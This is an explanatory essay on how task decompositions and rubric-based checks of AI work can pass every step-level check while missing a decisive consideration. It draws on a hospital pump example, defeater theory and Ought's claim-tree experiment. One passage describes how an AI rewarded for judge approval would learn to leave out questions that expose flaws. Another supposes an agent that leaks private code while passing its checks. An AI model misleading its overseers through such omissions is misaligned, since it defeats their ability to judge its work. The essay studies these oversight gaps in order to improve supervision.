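# Incomplete task decompositions that pass every step-level check

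## Task decomposition and checking it one step at a time

Task decomposition means answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and combining their answers. Engineers use it to argue that a reactor is safe, teachers to mark essays against a list of criteria, and AI developers to supervise systems whose work is hard to judge as a whole. The hard question is the *parent question*, and the easier ones are *subquestions*, each with its own *subanswer*. The set of subquestions is a *decomposition*. If a decomposition leaves out something that matters, a reviewer who checks it one step at a time may find every step correct and still approve a wrong conclusion.

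Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to buy infusion pump B, a device that pushes drugs and fluids into a patient's vein at a set rate. Nobody on the purchasing committee can weigh the whole question alone, so the committee splits it into three: whether B is cheaper than the current pump, whether it is at least as accurate, and whether the nurses can learn it before the switch-over date. The finance office, an engineer and the head nurse each take the question they know about, and each correctly answers yes.

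### Why people split questions they cannot judge whole

Task decomposition is attractive because no one has to understand the whole task. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the nonprofit research lab Ought, illustrates this with a thought experiment. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can answer many questions, but not one about an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose that person gets 100 assistants, copies of themselves who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. If each assistant also gets 100 assistants, the second level alone provides 10,000 quarter-hours, or 2,500 hours, of thought. Ought asks which tasks, if any, would remain out of reach if this process continued.

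Ought calls this *factored cognition*, which means breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. The helpers "don't know the big picture", which lets the scheme grow but also means that no helper is well placed to notice if the person at the top forgets to hand out a question.

*Recursive evaluation* applies the same idea to judging. A reviewer judges an answer by judging its subanswers, judges each of those by its own subanswers, and continues until the pieces are small enough to check directly. A *rubric* is a one-level version of this, a checklist that splits "is this answer good?" into separate yes-or-no items.

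AI has made all this more pressing, because AI systems now produce work that their supervisors struggle to assess. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), discusses tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its main example is deciding, from many experiments, whether a new AI system is covertly pursuing its own aims. One hope is to split such a task into easier parts, have people check those, and use their judgements to assess the main task. The paper lists several proposals of this kind. In recursive reward modelling, AI helpers assist people in judging the next system. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person decides. Iterated amplification resembles Ought's picture, with AI models as the assistants.

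Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the existing versions will work for this kind of research. Experts will still disagree about how to judge some of the parts, and splitting a task helps only as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. They also worry that the parts will be combined badly, since ten sound papers that share one hidden assumption can add up to an overconfident verdict. An incomplete list of parts is a related but separate problem, because it can cause harm even when everyone combines the listed parts sensibly.

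### Where piecewise checks already supervise AI

Rubrics are the most widespread case. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys their use in testing and training language models and in agents that write their own criteria. HealthBench, a test of how well models handle medical conversations, has 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 dialogues, or about ten per dialogue. In the most finely divided rubrics, each item is a proposition, and the grader judges only whether the answer meets it.

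In training, the checklist becomes the reward, the number that the training process pushes the model to raise. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives a simple version. A rubric has *m* criteria, a language model acting as verifier marks each one 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and the reward is the share passed:

reward = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the more general form, in which each criterion has its own weight. In both forms, a criterion that nobody wrote has no term in the sum and does not count towards *m*, so an answer with a fatal fault that no item mentions can receive the full reward.

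Developers also use process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of another model's reasoning instead of only its final answer, partly to catch right answers that came from bad logic. Other systems decompose the finished work of AI agents. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a language model splits a broad claim about what an agent has done into subclaims meant to be "individually necessary and jointly sufficient", so that the parent claim is true exactly when all the subclaims are. A claim that the agent did its job might become "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". The check depends on that equivalence. If the agent also published the company's private code while fixing the bug, both subclaims could be true even though it did the job badly.

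### Three questions for a reviewer

Someone reviewing the hospital's decision could ask three different things:

- Is each subanswer right? Is B really cheaper, and did the engineer test its accuracy properly?
- If the subanswers are right, does the parent's answer follow? Granted that B is cheaper, at least as accurate and learnable in time, should the hospital buy it?
- Do the subquestions cover everything that could change the parent's answer?

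In a *step-level check*, a reviewer judges one step alone, taking its subanswers as given. A decomposition is *sufficient* if it leaves out nothing that would change the parent's answer. A *sufficiency question* requires the reviewer to state explicitly whether the decomposition leaves out anything that matters.

The usual audit consists of the subanswer checks and the step-level checks. When Ought tested the idea on people, each judge (any person or AI model that carries out a check) saw a single step of a *claim tree*, which is a claim with its supporting subclaims and the evidence for each. At the top step, judges estimated how likely the main claim was, "assuming all of the subclaims are true". At lower steps, they estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations beneath it. The tree passed only if every step did. Judges also saw quotations that a second expert had picked to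 undermine the step, which could reveal an omitted fact. But judges were not asked whether the list of subclaims was complete.

Rubric scoring requires even less of the reviewer. The verifier decides whether each item holds, and a formula replaces the step-level check. Whoever writes the rubric must decide whether its items cover the whole task before seeing any answer. Chen and colleagues say a good rubric has explicit, structured, separable and verifiable criteria. They don't include completeness in this definition, though they do describe methods for finding gaps in coverage afterwards.

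In the hospital example, the reviewer confirms the three subanswers. The step-level check also passes, as it would for most sensible reviewers, because a cheaper pump that is just as accurate and that the staff can learn in time looks like a good buy. But nobody asked whether B's alarms work with the ward's monitors, and they don't. When a line blocks at night, the pump beeps in a closed room and nothing appears at the nurses' station. The hospital should not buy the pump, even though the reviewer answered both of the usual questions correctly.

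### What it means for a conclusion to follow

Whether the reviewer was wrong to accept that the conclusion follows from the three subanswers depends on how strictly one takes "follow". In a proof, a conclusion follows only if it cannot be false when the premises are true. By that standard, "cheaper, accurate, learnable, therefore buy" fails, and it would still fail with thirty more subquestions, because some further fact could always overturn it, such as a recall notice or the maker's approaching bankruptcy. A reviewer who insisted on proof would reject nearly every practical decomposition, including the good ones. Nearly all of this reviewer's objections would be *false alarms*, which are reports that something is missing when nothing is.

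Most practical reasoning is looser than deduction, and philosophers call it defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines a defeasible argument as one that is "rationally compelling but not deductively valid", which means that its premises support the conclusion but further information can still overturn it. Deduction is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never undoes an entailment. A proof can therefore be checked safely one step at a time, because if every step is valid and the starting points are true, nothing outside the proof can overturn its conclusion. New information can overturn a decision to buy something, a diagnosis or a verdict on an AI agent's work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and code, and that steps in open-ended agent work often lack answers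 that can be verified locally. Even if every step in such work were labeled perfectly, facts that no step mentions could still overturn the conclusion.

People cope with this by assuming that what is not on the list does not matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several examples of this habit. Travelers conclude that there is no flight at noon because the timetable doesn't list one. Early AI researchers faced what they called the qualification problem. Nobody can write out every way an action might fail, so a planning program has to presume that the action will succeed once a short list of prerequisites holds. Readers of a decomposition presume much the same thing. They take three subquestions about a pump to be the only ones that matter, and a reviewer who agrees that the conclusion follows is also assuming that nothing else is wrong with the pump.

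Safety engineers have one way to make that proviso explicit. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) discuss assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe or otherwise fit for its purpose, usually in the form of a claim tree. In one of their examples, a test process is sound if the means of judging test results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the software that will run. They observe that steps like this often support the parent claim without ensuring it. They recommend adding a side claim that failures of these three conditions are the only threats to sound testing, and requiring evidence for it, much as engineers search systematically for hazards. For drafts, they suggest a placeholder side claim that amounts to "something missing here", which stays unsupported as a reminder until somebody deals with it.

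Adding the side claim makes the step as rigorous as a proof, so the strict reading of "follow" becomes usable. But a reviewer still has to judge sufficiency, now as a separate subclaim. It is probably the hardest subclaim on the list, since the evidence for it has to come from a search for things nobody has yet thought of.

### Missing support and missing defeaters

Some omissions are easier to notice from inside a step than others. Suppose the committee had asked only whether B is cheaper and whether the nurses can learn it in time. The correct answer to both is "yes", but that doesn't justify buying a device that doses patients, because B might dose them wrongly. This is *missing support*, where the list lacks something the conclusion needs, so the conclusion does not follow even in the ordinary, forgiving sense of "follow". An attentive reviewer who sees only the two subanswers has a fair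 chance of objecting. The argument has this gap even if B is accurate and buying it would turn out well.

In the alarm case, by contrast, price, accuracy and ease of learning do support the purchase, but a separate fact overturns it. A *defeater* is a fact that overturns a conclusion the subanswers support. A decomposition has a *missing defeater* when no subquestion would reveal that fact. This kind of omission is harder to catch because the listed material looks sufficient, so the reviewer would have to think of alarms without a prompt.

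The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. His *Justification and Defeat* defines a rebutting defeater as a reason for denying the conclusion. The incompatible alarms are one, because they are a reason not to buy B. An undercutting defeater attacks the link between a reason and the conclusion. Looking red is normally a reason to think something is red, but not if all the light in the room is red. At the hospital, suppose a charity had offered to pay for whichever pump the committee picked. That would not count against B, but B's lower price would no longer be a reason to switch. The other two subanswers show only that B is no worse and not very hard to learn, so no reason to switch remains. A reviewer working from the list would miss this just as easily.

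The line between missing support and a missing defeater is not perfectly sharp, because it depends on what a competent reviewer takes for granted. If the hospital required proof of compatibility for every purchase, a list without the alarm question would lack support, and anyone who knew the rule could see the gap. If people instead assume that hospital equipment works together unless they hear otherwise, incompatible alarms are a defeater. A workable test is to show a competent reviewer only the listed subanswers. If the reviewer reasonably accepts the conclusion but some unlisted fact would reverse it, the omission is a missing defeater.

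A reviewer also can't tell from the file alone whether a decomposition is sufficient. A second hospital might have newer monitors that do pick up B's alarms. If its committee asks the same three questions and gets the same three true answers, the decomposition is sufficient there, at least as far as alarms go. The two hospitals' files could be identical word for word even though their wards differ.

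Writers on safety use "defeater" more broadly than philosophers do. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) applies it to anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim, including incomplete evidence, so many cases of missing support would qualify. In one of its examples, which does fit the philosophers' narrower sense, an operator claims that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise count doing some testing, but not enough, as undercutting. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes gaps that are visible in the argument from gaps that are not.

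*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a 2025 paper on arguments that an advanced AI system is safe, follows the Assurance 2.0 approach. Once a team finds a defeater, the claim it touches and every claim above it count as unsupported until the team refutes the defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt. Under that rule, a note reading "alarms may not work with ward monitors" would have frozen the purchase of pump B until someone tested the alarms with the monitors, but nobody at the hospital wrote one.

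## Theory: why a missing subquestion can escape every check

Some decompositions are immune to omissions. Suppose a caretaker wants to know whether a building is empty before locking it. The building has four floors and no other space, and four colleagues search one floor each and correctly report that nobody is there. Then the building is empty, whatever the caretaker forgot to ask. If somebody turns out to be asleep in a basement, one of the listed claims, that the building has no space apart from its four floors, was false.

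The same holds whenever the subanswers logically entail the parent's answer, as the premises of a proof entail its conclusion. If the parent's answer is false, at least one subanswer must also be false, and an ordinary check of that subanswer may find the error.

People can still forget a subquestion in a deductive argument, but then the step visibly fails, because a deductive step can only be missing support, not a defeater. For example, a pupil who splits 26 × 14 into 20 × 14 and 6 × 14 gets 280 + 84 = 364. If the pupil forgets the 6 × 14, the remaining subanswer is correct, but anyone who checks the step can see that 20 is not 26.

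This protection extends only as far as the wording of the parent question. If a program's specification doesn't mention private data, engineers can correctly prove that the program meets it even if the program leaks private data. The omission is one level up, in the non-deductive step from "the program meets its specification" to "the program is safe to use".

Omissions cause errors when the subanswers support the conclusion but don't entail it. Such a step can still sound deductive because the speaker and the listener both assume that nothing else matters. "All four floors are clear, so the building is empty" sounds valid to anyone who doesn't think of a basement, and the case for pump B relies on the same unstated assumption.

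### Writing the hidden premise down

The hospital committee could make its argument deductive by adding a fourth claim, that no other fact makes buying B a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of side claim for safety arguments, and it moves the uncertainty into the new claim without reducing it. Suppose that 86% of the pumps that get three yeses turn out to be good purchases. Without the fourth claim, a judge should put the probability that the conclusion follows at 0.86. With it, the judge can put that probability at 1, but the fourth claim has a probability of 0.86, so the chance of a bad purchase is still 14%.

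Writing down the fourth claim still helps, because the committee can then make somebody responsible for it and demand evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on who looked for problems and how hard they looked. In a debate between two AI systems, the opponent can attack the fourth claim like any other.

Splitting the claim up doesn't remove the uncertainty either. The committee could replace it with "the alarms work with the ward's monitors", "the maker will go on supplying spare parts" and "nothing else makes buying B a mistake". The last is the original claim again, slightly more likely to be true because it covers less. However often the committee splits the claim, it eventually has to accept a "nothing else" claim because it trusts the search.

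### What a careful judge should say about the pump

Suppose B gets its three yeses, and that among pumps with three yeses 10% have alarms that don't work with the ward's monitors. If the alarms are compatible, the purchase turns out well with probability 0.95. If they are incompatible, the probability is 0.05, since a few wards could cope by keeping a nurse within earshot. A judge who sees only the three yeses should say:

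0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

This is the right estimate given what the judge knows. The judge could reach it without thinking of alarms, because a record of how earlier purchases with the same three yes answers turned out would lead to the same figure.

Suppose the hospital buys whenever the estimate is above 0.8, so it buys every pump of this kind. Out of 100 purchases, 14 will go wrong on average, 9 or 10 of them with incompatible alarms. The judge made no error in any of those 9 or 10. If the list had included the alarm question, the hospital would have rejected the 10 incompatible pumps, bought the other 90 and regretted only 4 or 5. Better judges for the three-question list would not have prevented any of the purchases with incompatible alarms.

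The hospital can at least see from an estimate of 0.86 that something may be wrong. In a larger claim tree, each step can look much safer. Suppose each step independently has a 2% chance of missing a defeater that would overturn the main conclusion. A well-calibrated judge then gives every step 0.98, which most reviewers would pass. The chance that the whole tree is free of such omissions is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, with ten steps, and 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, with fifty.

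### Who wrote the list

The figure of 0.86 also assumes that the judge can learn nothing from the absence of an alarm question. That is reasonable if the author of the list never thinks about alarms, but other authors have other habits. Let *a* be the chance that the author leaves the alarm question out when the alarms are incompatible, and *b* the chance of leaving it out when they are compatible. If the question is absent, the chance that the alarms are incompatible is:

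0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9*b*)

The first four rows of the table apply this formula. The last row describes an author who chooses the pump as well as the questions.

| What the author does | Chance that the alarms are incompatible | Probability that the purchase is good |
|---|---|---|
| Never thinks about alarms | 10% | 0.86 |
| Raises alarms half the time when they are incompatible, never otherwise | 5% | 0.90 |
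| Always raises alarms when they are incompatible, never otherwise | 0% | 0.95 |
| Advertises compatible alarms half the time, never mentions incompatible ones | 18% | 0.79 |
| Proposes only pumps with incompatible alarms and never mentions them | 100% | 0.05 |

In every row the judge reads the same three questions and the same three true answers, yet the right response ranges from near-certain approval to near-certain rejection. It depends on how the list of questions was written, which the file doesn't show and judges seldom know for certain. If one proposal in ten came from the author in the last row and the rest from the author in the first, the right estimate would be 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.78, and the hospital should no longer buy on three yes answers alone.

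A judge can treat silence about alarms as a bad sign only after thinking of alarms. Sellers of compatible pumps would then have a reason to mention their alarms, and the judge could soon identify the other sellers by their silence, but the judge could also simply ask. A judge who hasn't thought of alarms can only distrust lists in general, which means marking down good proposals along with bad ones.

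This kind of selection can happen even if the author doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose developers train an AI system to write decompositions and reward it whenever the judge approves the conclusion. When the alarms are incompatible, the judge rejects the conclusion if the list includes the alarm question and approves it at 0.86 if the list omits it. When the alarms are compatible, the judge approves the conclusion either way. Omitting the question therefore never lowers the reward and sometimes raises it. Training would tend to remove the habit of asking it, which is what makes the author in the third row trustworthy.

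### Why spot checks miss a single omission

Supervisors of a very large decomposition may be able to check only a random sample of its steps. Sampling works well when many steps are false. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 steps are false and that the judge recognizes any false step it checks. The chance that 60 randomly chosen steps are all true is roughly 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%, so the sample includes at least one false step about 95% of the time.

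Now suppose that every subanswer is true and the only flaw is a subquestion missing from one step. The sample includes that step 6% of the time. Even then, nothing written in the step is wrong, so the judge has to notice the omission. If the judge does so one time in four, the spot check catches the flaw with probability 0.06 × 0.25, or 1.5%.

Checking more steps helps only up to a point. A judge who checked all 1,000 would catch the omission only a quarter of the time. If eleven judges each checked every step independently, at least one would catch it about 96% of the time, since 0.75¹¹ is about 0.04. But that takes 11,000 checks, and real judges aren't independent. If they all trained at the same hospital, or are all copies of one AI model, they may share the same gap in their knowledge, in which case the other ten add little to the first.

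False alarms also accumulate. If a judge wrongly reports an omission in 5% of sound steps, 11,000 checks yield about 550 false reports and two or three correct ones, and someone has to sort through them.

Debate deals with rare flaws differently, by letting an opponent choose which step the judge examines. This works if the opponent knows where the flaw is, but in what researchers call obfuscated arguments, neither debater can point to the faulty step.

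### Why local review cannot certify that nothing is missing

The spot-check figures depend on an assumed rate of noticing, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that even a perfect judge could not certify that a list is complete. They study the answer keys, test suites and rubrics that AI models write to define what counts as correct, but the argument applies equally well to a list of subquestions. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who surveyed rubrics.)

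In their setting, *V* is the set of every candidate for the list, *S\** is the set of candidates that belong on it, and *Ŝ* is the set the author wrote down. An over-inclusion is a candidate in *Ŝ* that doesn't belong, and an omission is a candidate that belongs but isn't in *Ŝ*. For the pump, *V* would be every question anyone could raise about the purchase, *S\** the questions that could change the decision, and *Ŝ* the committee's three questions.

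Chen and colleagues then make three assumptions about the reviewer:

- The reviewer has perfect judgement about single candidates. For any candidate the reviewer names, the reviewer learns for certain whether it belongs.
- The reviewer can ask about fewer candidates than there are candidates missing from the list.
- The reviewer has no certificate of coverage. Nobody has told the reviewer how many candidates belong, or which categories they have to cover.

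The reviewer can then easily find over-inclusions by asking about each item on the list, which takes three queries for the committee's three questions.

Omissions are different, and the proof compares two possible worlds. Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, 997 of them not on the committee's list, and the reviewer has time to ask about 100 of those 997. In world A, only the three listed questions matter. In world B, the alarm question matters too, and it is one of the 897 that the reviewer never asked about. The reviewer gets identical answers in both worlds and so must reach the same verdict, but "the list is complete" is correct only in A.

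The argument still holds for any larger budget below 997, because at least one question remains unnamed and world B can be built around it. The reviewer can tell the worlds apart only by naming the alarm question, which the author of the list failed to do, and perfect judgement about named questions doesn't help with thinking of new ones.

Chen and colleagues say this holds for any reviewer, human or machine. They conclude that an omission "cannot be certified absent", not that reviewers cannot notice one, since a reviewer may well happen to name the right candidate. A coverage certificate helps somewhat. A reviewer who knows that ten questions matter and sees nine on the list knows that one is missing, but still has to find it. Such certificates are usually unavailable when the author is still trying to work out what belongs on the full list.

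Some domains come with a certificate. The caretaker's building has a floor plan, and anyone can compare the searches with it. When a short rule defines the right set, such as "every word on this page that contains a double letter", a program can test every candidate. In such cases the second assumption fails, so the impossibility result doesn't apply. Buying a pump and deciding whether an AI agent did its job well come with no such certificate.

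The mathematics is simple and adds little to the observation that nobody can vouch for what nobody has examined. In some ways the assumptions make the reviewer's task easier than it is in practice. Real reviewers have no finite list of the questions one could ask about a pump, and they sometimes misjudge whether a question matters. The perfect judge also assesses one candidate at a time, but some facts matter only in combination. A quiet alarm and a closed door may each be harmless, but together they can leave a blocked line unnoticed all night. With 1,000 candidates there are 499,500 pairs to consider.

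The result is pessimistic because it assumes the worst case, World B, where the omission is always wherever the reviewer didn't look. Real omissions don't depend on where the reviewer looks, and an experienced ward nurse might well ask about alarms in her first ten questions. So the result rules out a guarantee, but a well-chosen search can still help a great deal. In the pump example, one good question moves the judge from 0.86 to either 0.95 or 0.05.

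A reviewer who only deletes errors cannot fix omissions. Suppose an exam question has twelve acceptable answers, and the answer key lists eight of them plus two wrong ones. A perfect reviewer of this kind removes the two wrong answers, but the key still lacks four acceptable ones, and further rounds of the same review will change nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that such review makes answer keys too strict. In their audit experiment, AI reviewers were much worse at restoring deleted entries than at spotting planted wrong ones.

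Deleting a subquestion causes the opposite problem. Each subquestion is a test the conclusion must pass, so a missing one lets bad conclusions through. The errors that deletion fixes are also less serious than the ones it causes, since an irrelevant subquestion, such as whether B is the same color as the old pump, mostly just wastes time.

### Knowledge that nobody calls on

People often notice a missing consideration without searching for it. A cook who reads "walnuts" in a recipe might remember that a guest is allergic, even though nobody asked about allergies. People recall much of what they know about exceptions only when something prompts them.

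One objection to factored cognition is that it cuts off this kind of prompting. The engineer who tested pump B's accuracy may have worked on that ward for years and know how old its monitors are. If she had been in the room when somebody said "so we'll buy B", she might have remembered the monitors and interrupted. In a factored scheme, she hands in her accuracy report before anyone reaches a conclusion, so nothing prompts her to recall the fact that would have stopped the purchase.

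A natural reply is that the person at the top can repair the loss by asking a worker, in one more subquestion, what else might matter. This takes little extra work, and some workers will surely say something useful.

How useful the answer is depends on what the worker sees. If the question comes at the start, the worker has no findings to react to and must think of alarms unprompted. If it comes at the end, the person asking has to pass on everything the others have learned, and the scheme is partly meant to spare each worker from absorbing all that.

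People also tend to work out what to ask as they go, because each answer suggests the next question. A worker with 15 minutes can do this only a few times. On a hard problem, finding the right questions may be most of the work. If so, delegating "what should I ask?" to a helper with the same 15 minutes leaves the helper with the same difficulty.

Information also gets lost as results go back to the committee. The engineer might notice during her tests that the pump's alarm is barely audible. The alarm doesn't affect accuracy, so she reports only "yes, at least as accurate," and the committee never learns about the problem.

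Defenders of the approach can answer that a large enough tree of workers wouldn't depend on any one worker being reminded of the right consideration at the right moment. Some helpers could propose thousands of considerations and others could test them one by one. If every worker has two helpers, and each of those has two more, a tree 99 levels deep below the top worker contains about 10³⁰ workers. Nobody would hire that many people, but the hope behind iterated amplification is that a trained AI model could stand in for such a tree.

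In the terms of the two-worlds argument, this lets the reviewer make many more queries. It should work well where the relevant considerations form a list that a long search can cover. It is less promising where facts matter only in combination, or where all the helpers are copies of one model and miss the same things. A bigger search also produces more false warnings. If helpers test 10,000 irrelevant considerations and wrongly call one in a hundred serious, the person at the top receives 100 baseless warnings and has to work out whether the alarm problem is real.

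An easier repair is to consult the workers again once there is a conclusion. The committee could tell the engineer that it plans to buy B because B is cheaper, accurate and easy to learn, and ask whether she knows of any reason not to. This puts a sufficiency question to someone with relevant knowledge, and prompts her roughly as the meeting would have. Only experiments can show how often people or AI models answer such questions well.

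This would take three short conversations at the hospital. In a decomposition with 1,000 steps and a different worker on each, showing every worker every intermediate conclusion would take a million readings, so somebody has to decide which workers see which conclusions, and that choice can itself leave out the one person who knows about the monitors.

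## Experiments with people: argument steps and fault trees

In 2020, Ought tried step-level checks with people, using film reviews. An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a *root claim*, the claim at the top of a claim tree. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. One example was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The same expert then built a tree of subclaims and short quotations to support the claim, whether or not it was true.

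A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step. Ought let this expert use only quotations from the review, so they couldn't explain an objection or point out that something was missing. The judges never saw the review, and Ought meant each judge to know only one step of the tree, but the pool of judges was small and many people judged several steps of the same tree. Ought asked them whether this had given them extra context and discarded the judgements of those who said yes.

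### Turning judgements into a verdict

Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim, which showed how well people could guess. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and another 200 of rebuttal. At depth 2, a layer of subclaims linked the claim to the quotations, and different judges took different steps. Judges at the top step were told to assume that all of the subclaims were true and asked "how likely is the root claim to be true?" Judges at the lower steps were asked "Given these quotes, how likely is the subclaim to be true?" All judges answered with a percentage.

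At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their answers by taking the value at a chosen percentile. If four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. The step passes if that value is above a chosen threshold, and the tree passes only if every step does. This rule favors rejecting false claims over accepting every true one, which was also Ought's priority.

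The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. Ought built 51, but two had too few judgements. Participants made 2,722 judgements, 1,552 of them on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees.

At depth 0 the judges were guessing. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to pick "true" or "false", they were right on 20 of the 51 claims. For each depth, Ought searched for the percentile and threshold at which the most true claims were accepted while *precision*, the share of accepted claims that were true, stayed above 80%. In the table below, *recall* is the share of true claims that were accepted, and *accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that were right. The counts for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees.

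| Depth | Percentile, threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of about 0.51, so evidence helped the judges somewhat. But these figures overstate the method's performance, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. Only 11 claims passed at depth 2, and passing one more false claim would have lowered precision from 0.91 to 0.83. Other settings did much worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision at depth 2 was about 0.6. With the median and a threshold of 75%, it was 0.60 and recall fell to 0.25. The experiment also doesn't show that depth 2 beats depth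 1, because the two scores are close and the judges at the top of a depth-2 tree had the slight advantage of reading up to 400 characters of subclaims.

Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they leaned towards yes. For most steps the average answer was above 50%, even where the experts had written the claim to be false. This explains why an odd setting, the 1st percentile of the answers, worked best at depth 2. With seven or eight answers, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest one, so the most doubtful judge decides. With an average or a majority vote, the other judges would outweigh the one person who saw a problem. The rule also causes more false alarms, as in the earlier spot-check example. A depth-2 tree collected about 32 judgements, and almost any one of them below 23% could make the tree fail, which helps to explain why 14 of the 24 true claims failed.

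### Nine false claims that passed

To study the mistakes, Ought used an intermediate rule, with a 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. Under that rule, 9 of the 25 false claims passed and 12 of the 24 true claims failed.

Every quotation came word for word from the review, so no tree rested on invented evidence. If the root claim was false, the problem had to be in a step. Either the material in that step didn't support the claim above it, or it did but the rest of the review overturned the claim. The 25 false claims are therefore a rough test of whether judges notice omissions. The judges rejected 16 of them (64%), but they also rejected half of the true claims, so some of those 16 rejections probably came from general doubt rather than from noticing an omission.

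Ought reviewed the nine trees and noted what seemed to have contributed substantially to each mistake. In eight, judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. Eight also contained steps that were too complex, for instance because the judge had to weigh fine points of a claim's phrasing. Seven trees had both problems, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They may often be the same problem, since a judge busy with subtle wording has less attention for what the wording leaves out.

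Ambiguous or figurative evidence contributed to three of the nine, and badly chosen rebuttals to two. In three trees, all among the eight with overlooked evidence, Ought decided on reflection that the root claim was not necessarily false. That leaves only five clear cases of overlooked evidence, and Ought identified them by reading its own trees.

### A banned film and some angry activists

One of Ought's two worked examples concerns a film that China had banned. According to the root claim, the reviewer was glad that the film's political statement had reached a worldwide audience in spite of the ban. The judges had four subclaims, which Ought gives in simplified form:

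- The reviewer stresses the film's political message about Chinese history.
- The reviewer stresses its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes how politically charged its reception was.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The fourth subclaim is about the film, while the root claim is about the film's political statement. No subclaim connects the reviewer's excitement with the politics, so this is a case of missing support. In fact, the film's artistic take on history had excited the reviewer. A judge could have caught the gap by comparing the two claims, without knowing anything about the film. The judges missed it, perhaps because the other three subclaims are about politics and made the fourth sound political too.

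This gap is less obvious than the one in a pump list with no question about accuracy. Someone who noticed it might still think the root claim more likely than not. The second expert couldn't point it out, because Ought's rules allowed only sentences from the review, and a review that never praises the film's politics has no sentence stating that the praise is missing.

In the other example, the judges may have done nothing wrong. The root claim was that the film features a group of high-school activists. The evidence was two quotations, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The words "kids" and "brats" suggest teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Anyone who reads the whole review can work this out from remarks such as the mention that one of the group is a college graduate.

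Ought says that many of its claims had this structure, and describes it with probabilities. Let *S* be the false claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text of the review:

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The claim is more than 60% likely for someone who has read only the quotation and less than 10% likely for someone who has read everything. This is a missing defeater. The quotation is good evidence, so a judge who answers 65% is right, just as the judge who put pump B at 0.86 was right. The step therefore passes a 50% threshold, and more careful judges would pass it too. A higher threshold would reject the claim, but it would also reject every true claim whose evidence is equally strong.

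A suspicious judge might go lower than 60%. The expert who wrote the false claim also chose the quotations, and probably looked for the most misleading ones. A judge who knew this, and knew that half the claims were false, would have reason to give less weight to a short, suggestive quotation.

The rebuttals should have caught cases like this, since the review contained the overturning facts, but those facts often didn't fit into 200 characters. Ought says a quotation of about 300 characters would sometimes have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was scattered over the whole review, which could be 5,000 characters long.

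Losing context hurt true claims as well. For 6 of the 12 that failed, Ought blamed ambiguous or indirect evidence that was hard to fit into a small tree. One review describes a film's heroine coping with a racist at her nursing home job, a driver whose truck belches smoke and a stranger who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is favorable, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality. A tree that quotes only one or two of those sentences doesn't support the true claim that the reviewer liked the film, and a judge would be right to doubt it. The experts' mistakes also contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 failures.

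### Fixes that Ought proposed but did not try

Ought's first suggestion for both overlooked evidence and ambiguous quotations was to let the second expert make claims as well as quote. Each rebuttal claim would have its own supporting quotations and could itself be rebutted. The second expert could then write that none of the subclaims links the reviewer's excitement to the film's politics, or collect the scattered hints about the activists' ages in one sentence. Debate takes this idea further by letting an opponent argue freely.

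Ought's other suggestions were more routine. It proposed better instructions and training for judges, including practice with figurative language. It also proposed having several people review each root claim before anyone built a tree on it, and using simpler steps, which would require larger trees. It had not tried any of these and said it couldn't be confident they would work.

Larger trees could help because a simpler step gives a judge less to overlook, but every added step can also omit something. The rule that one weak step fails the whole tree also rejects more sound trees as trees grow. If a sound step passes 90% of the time, a sound tree with 4 steps passes about 66% of the time and one with 20 steps about 12%. Ought's list of fixes doesn't include asking judges separately whether the subclaims are complete, although better instructions could have included that question.

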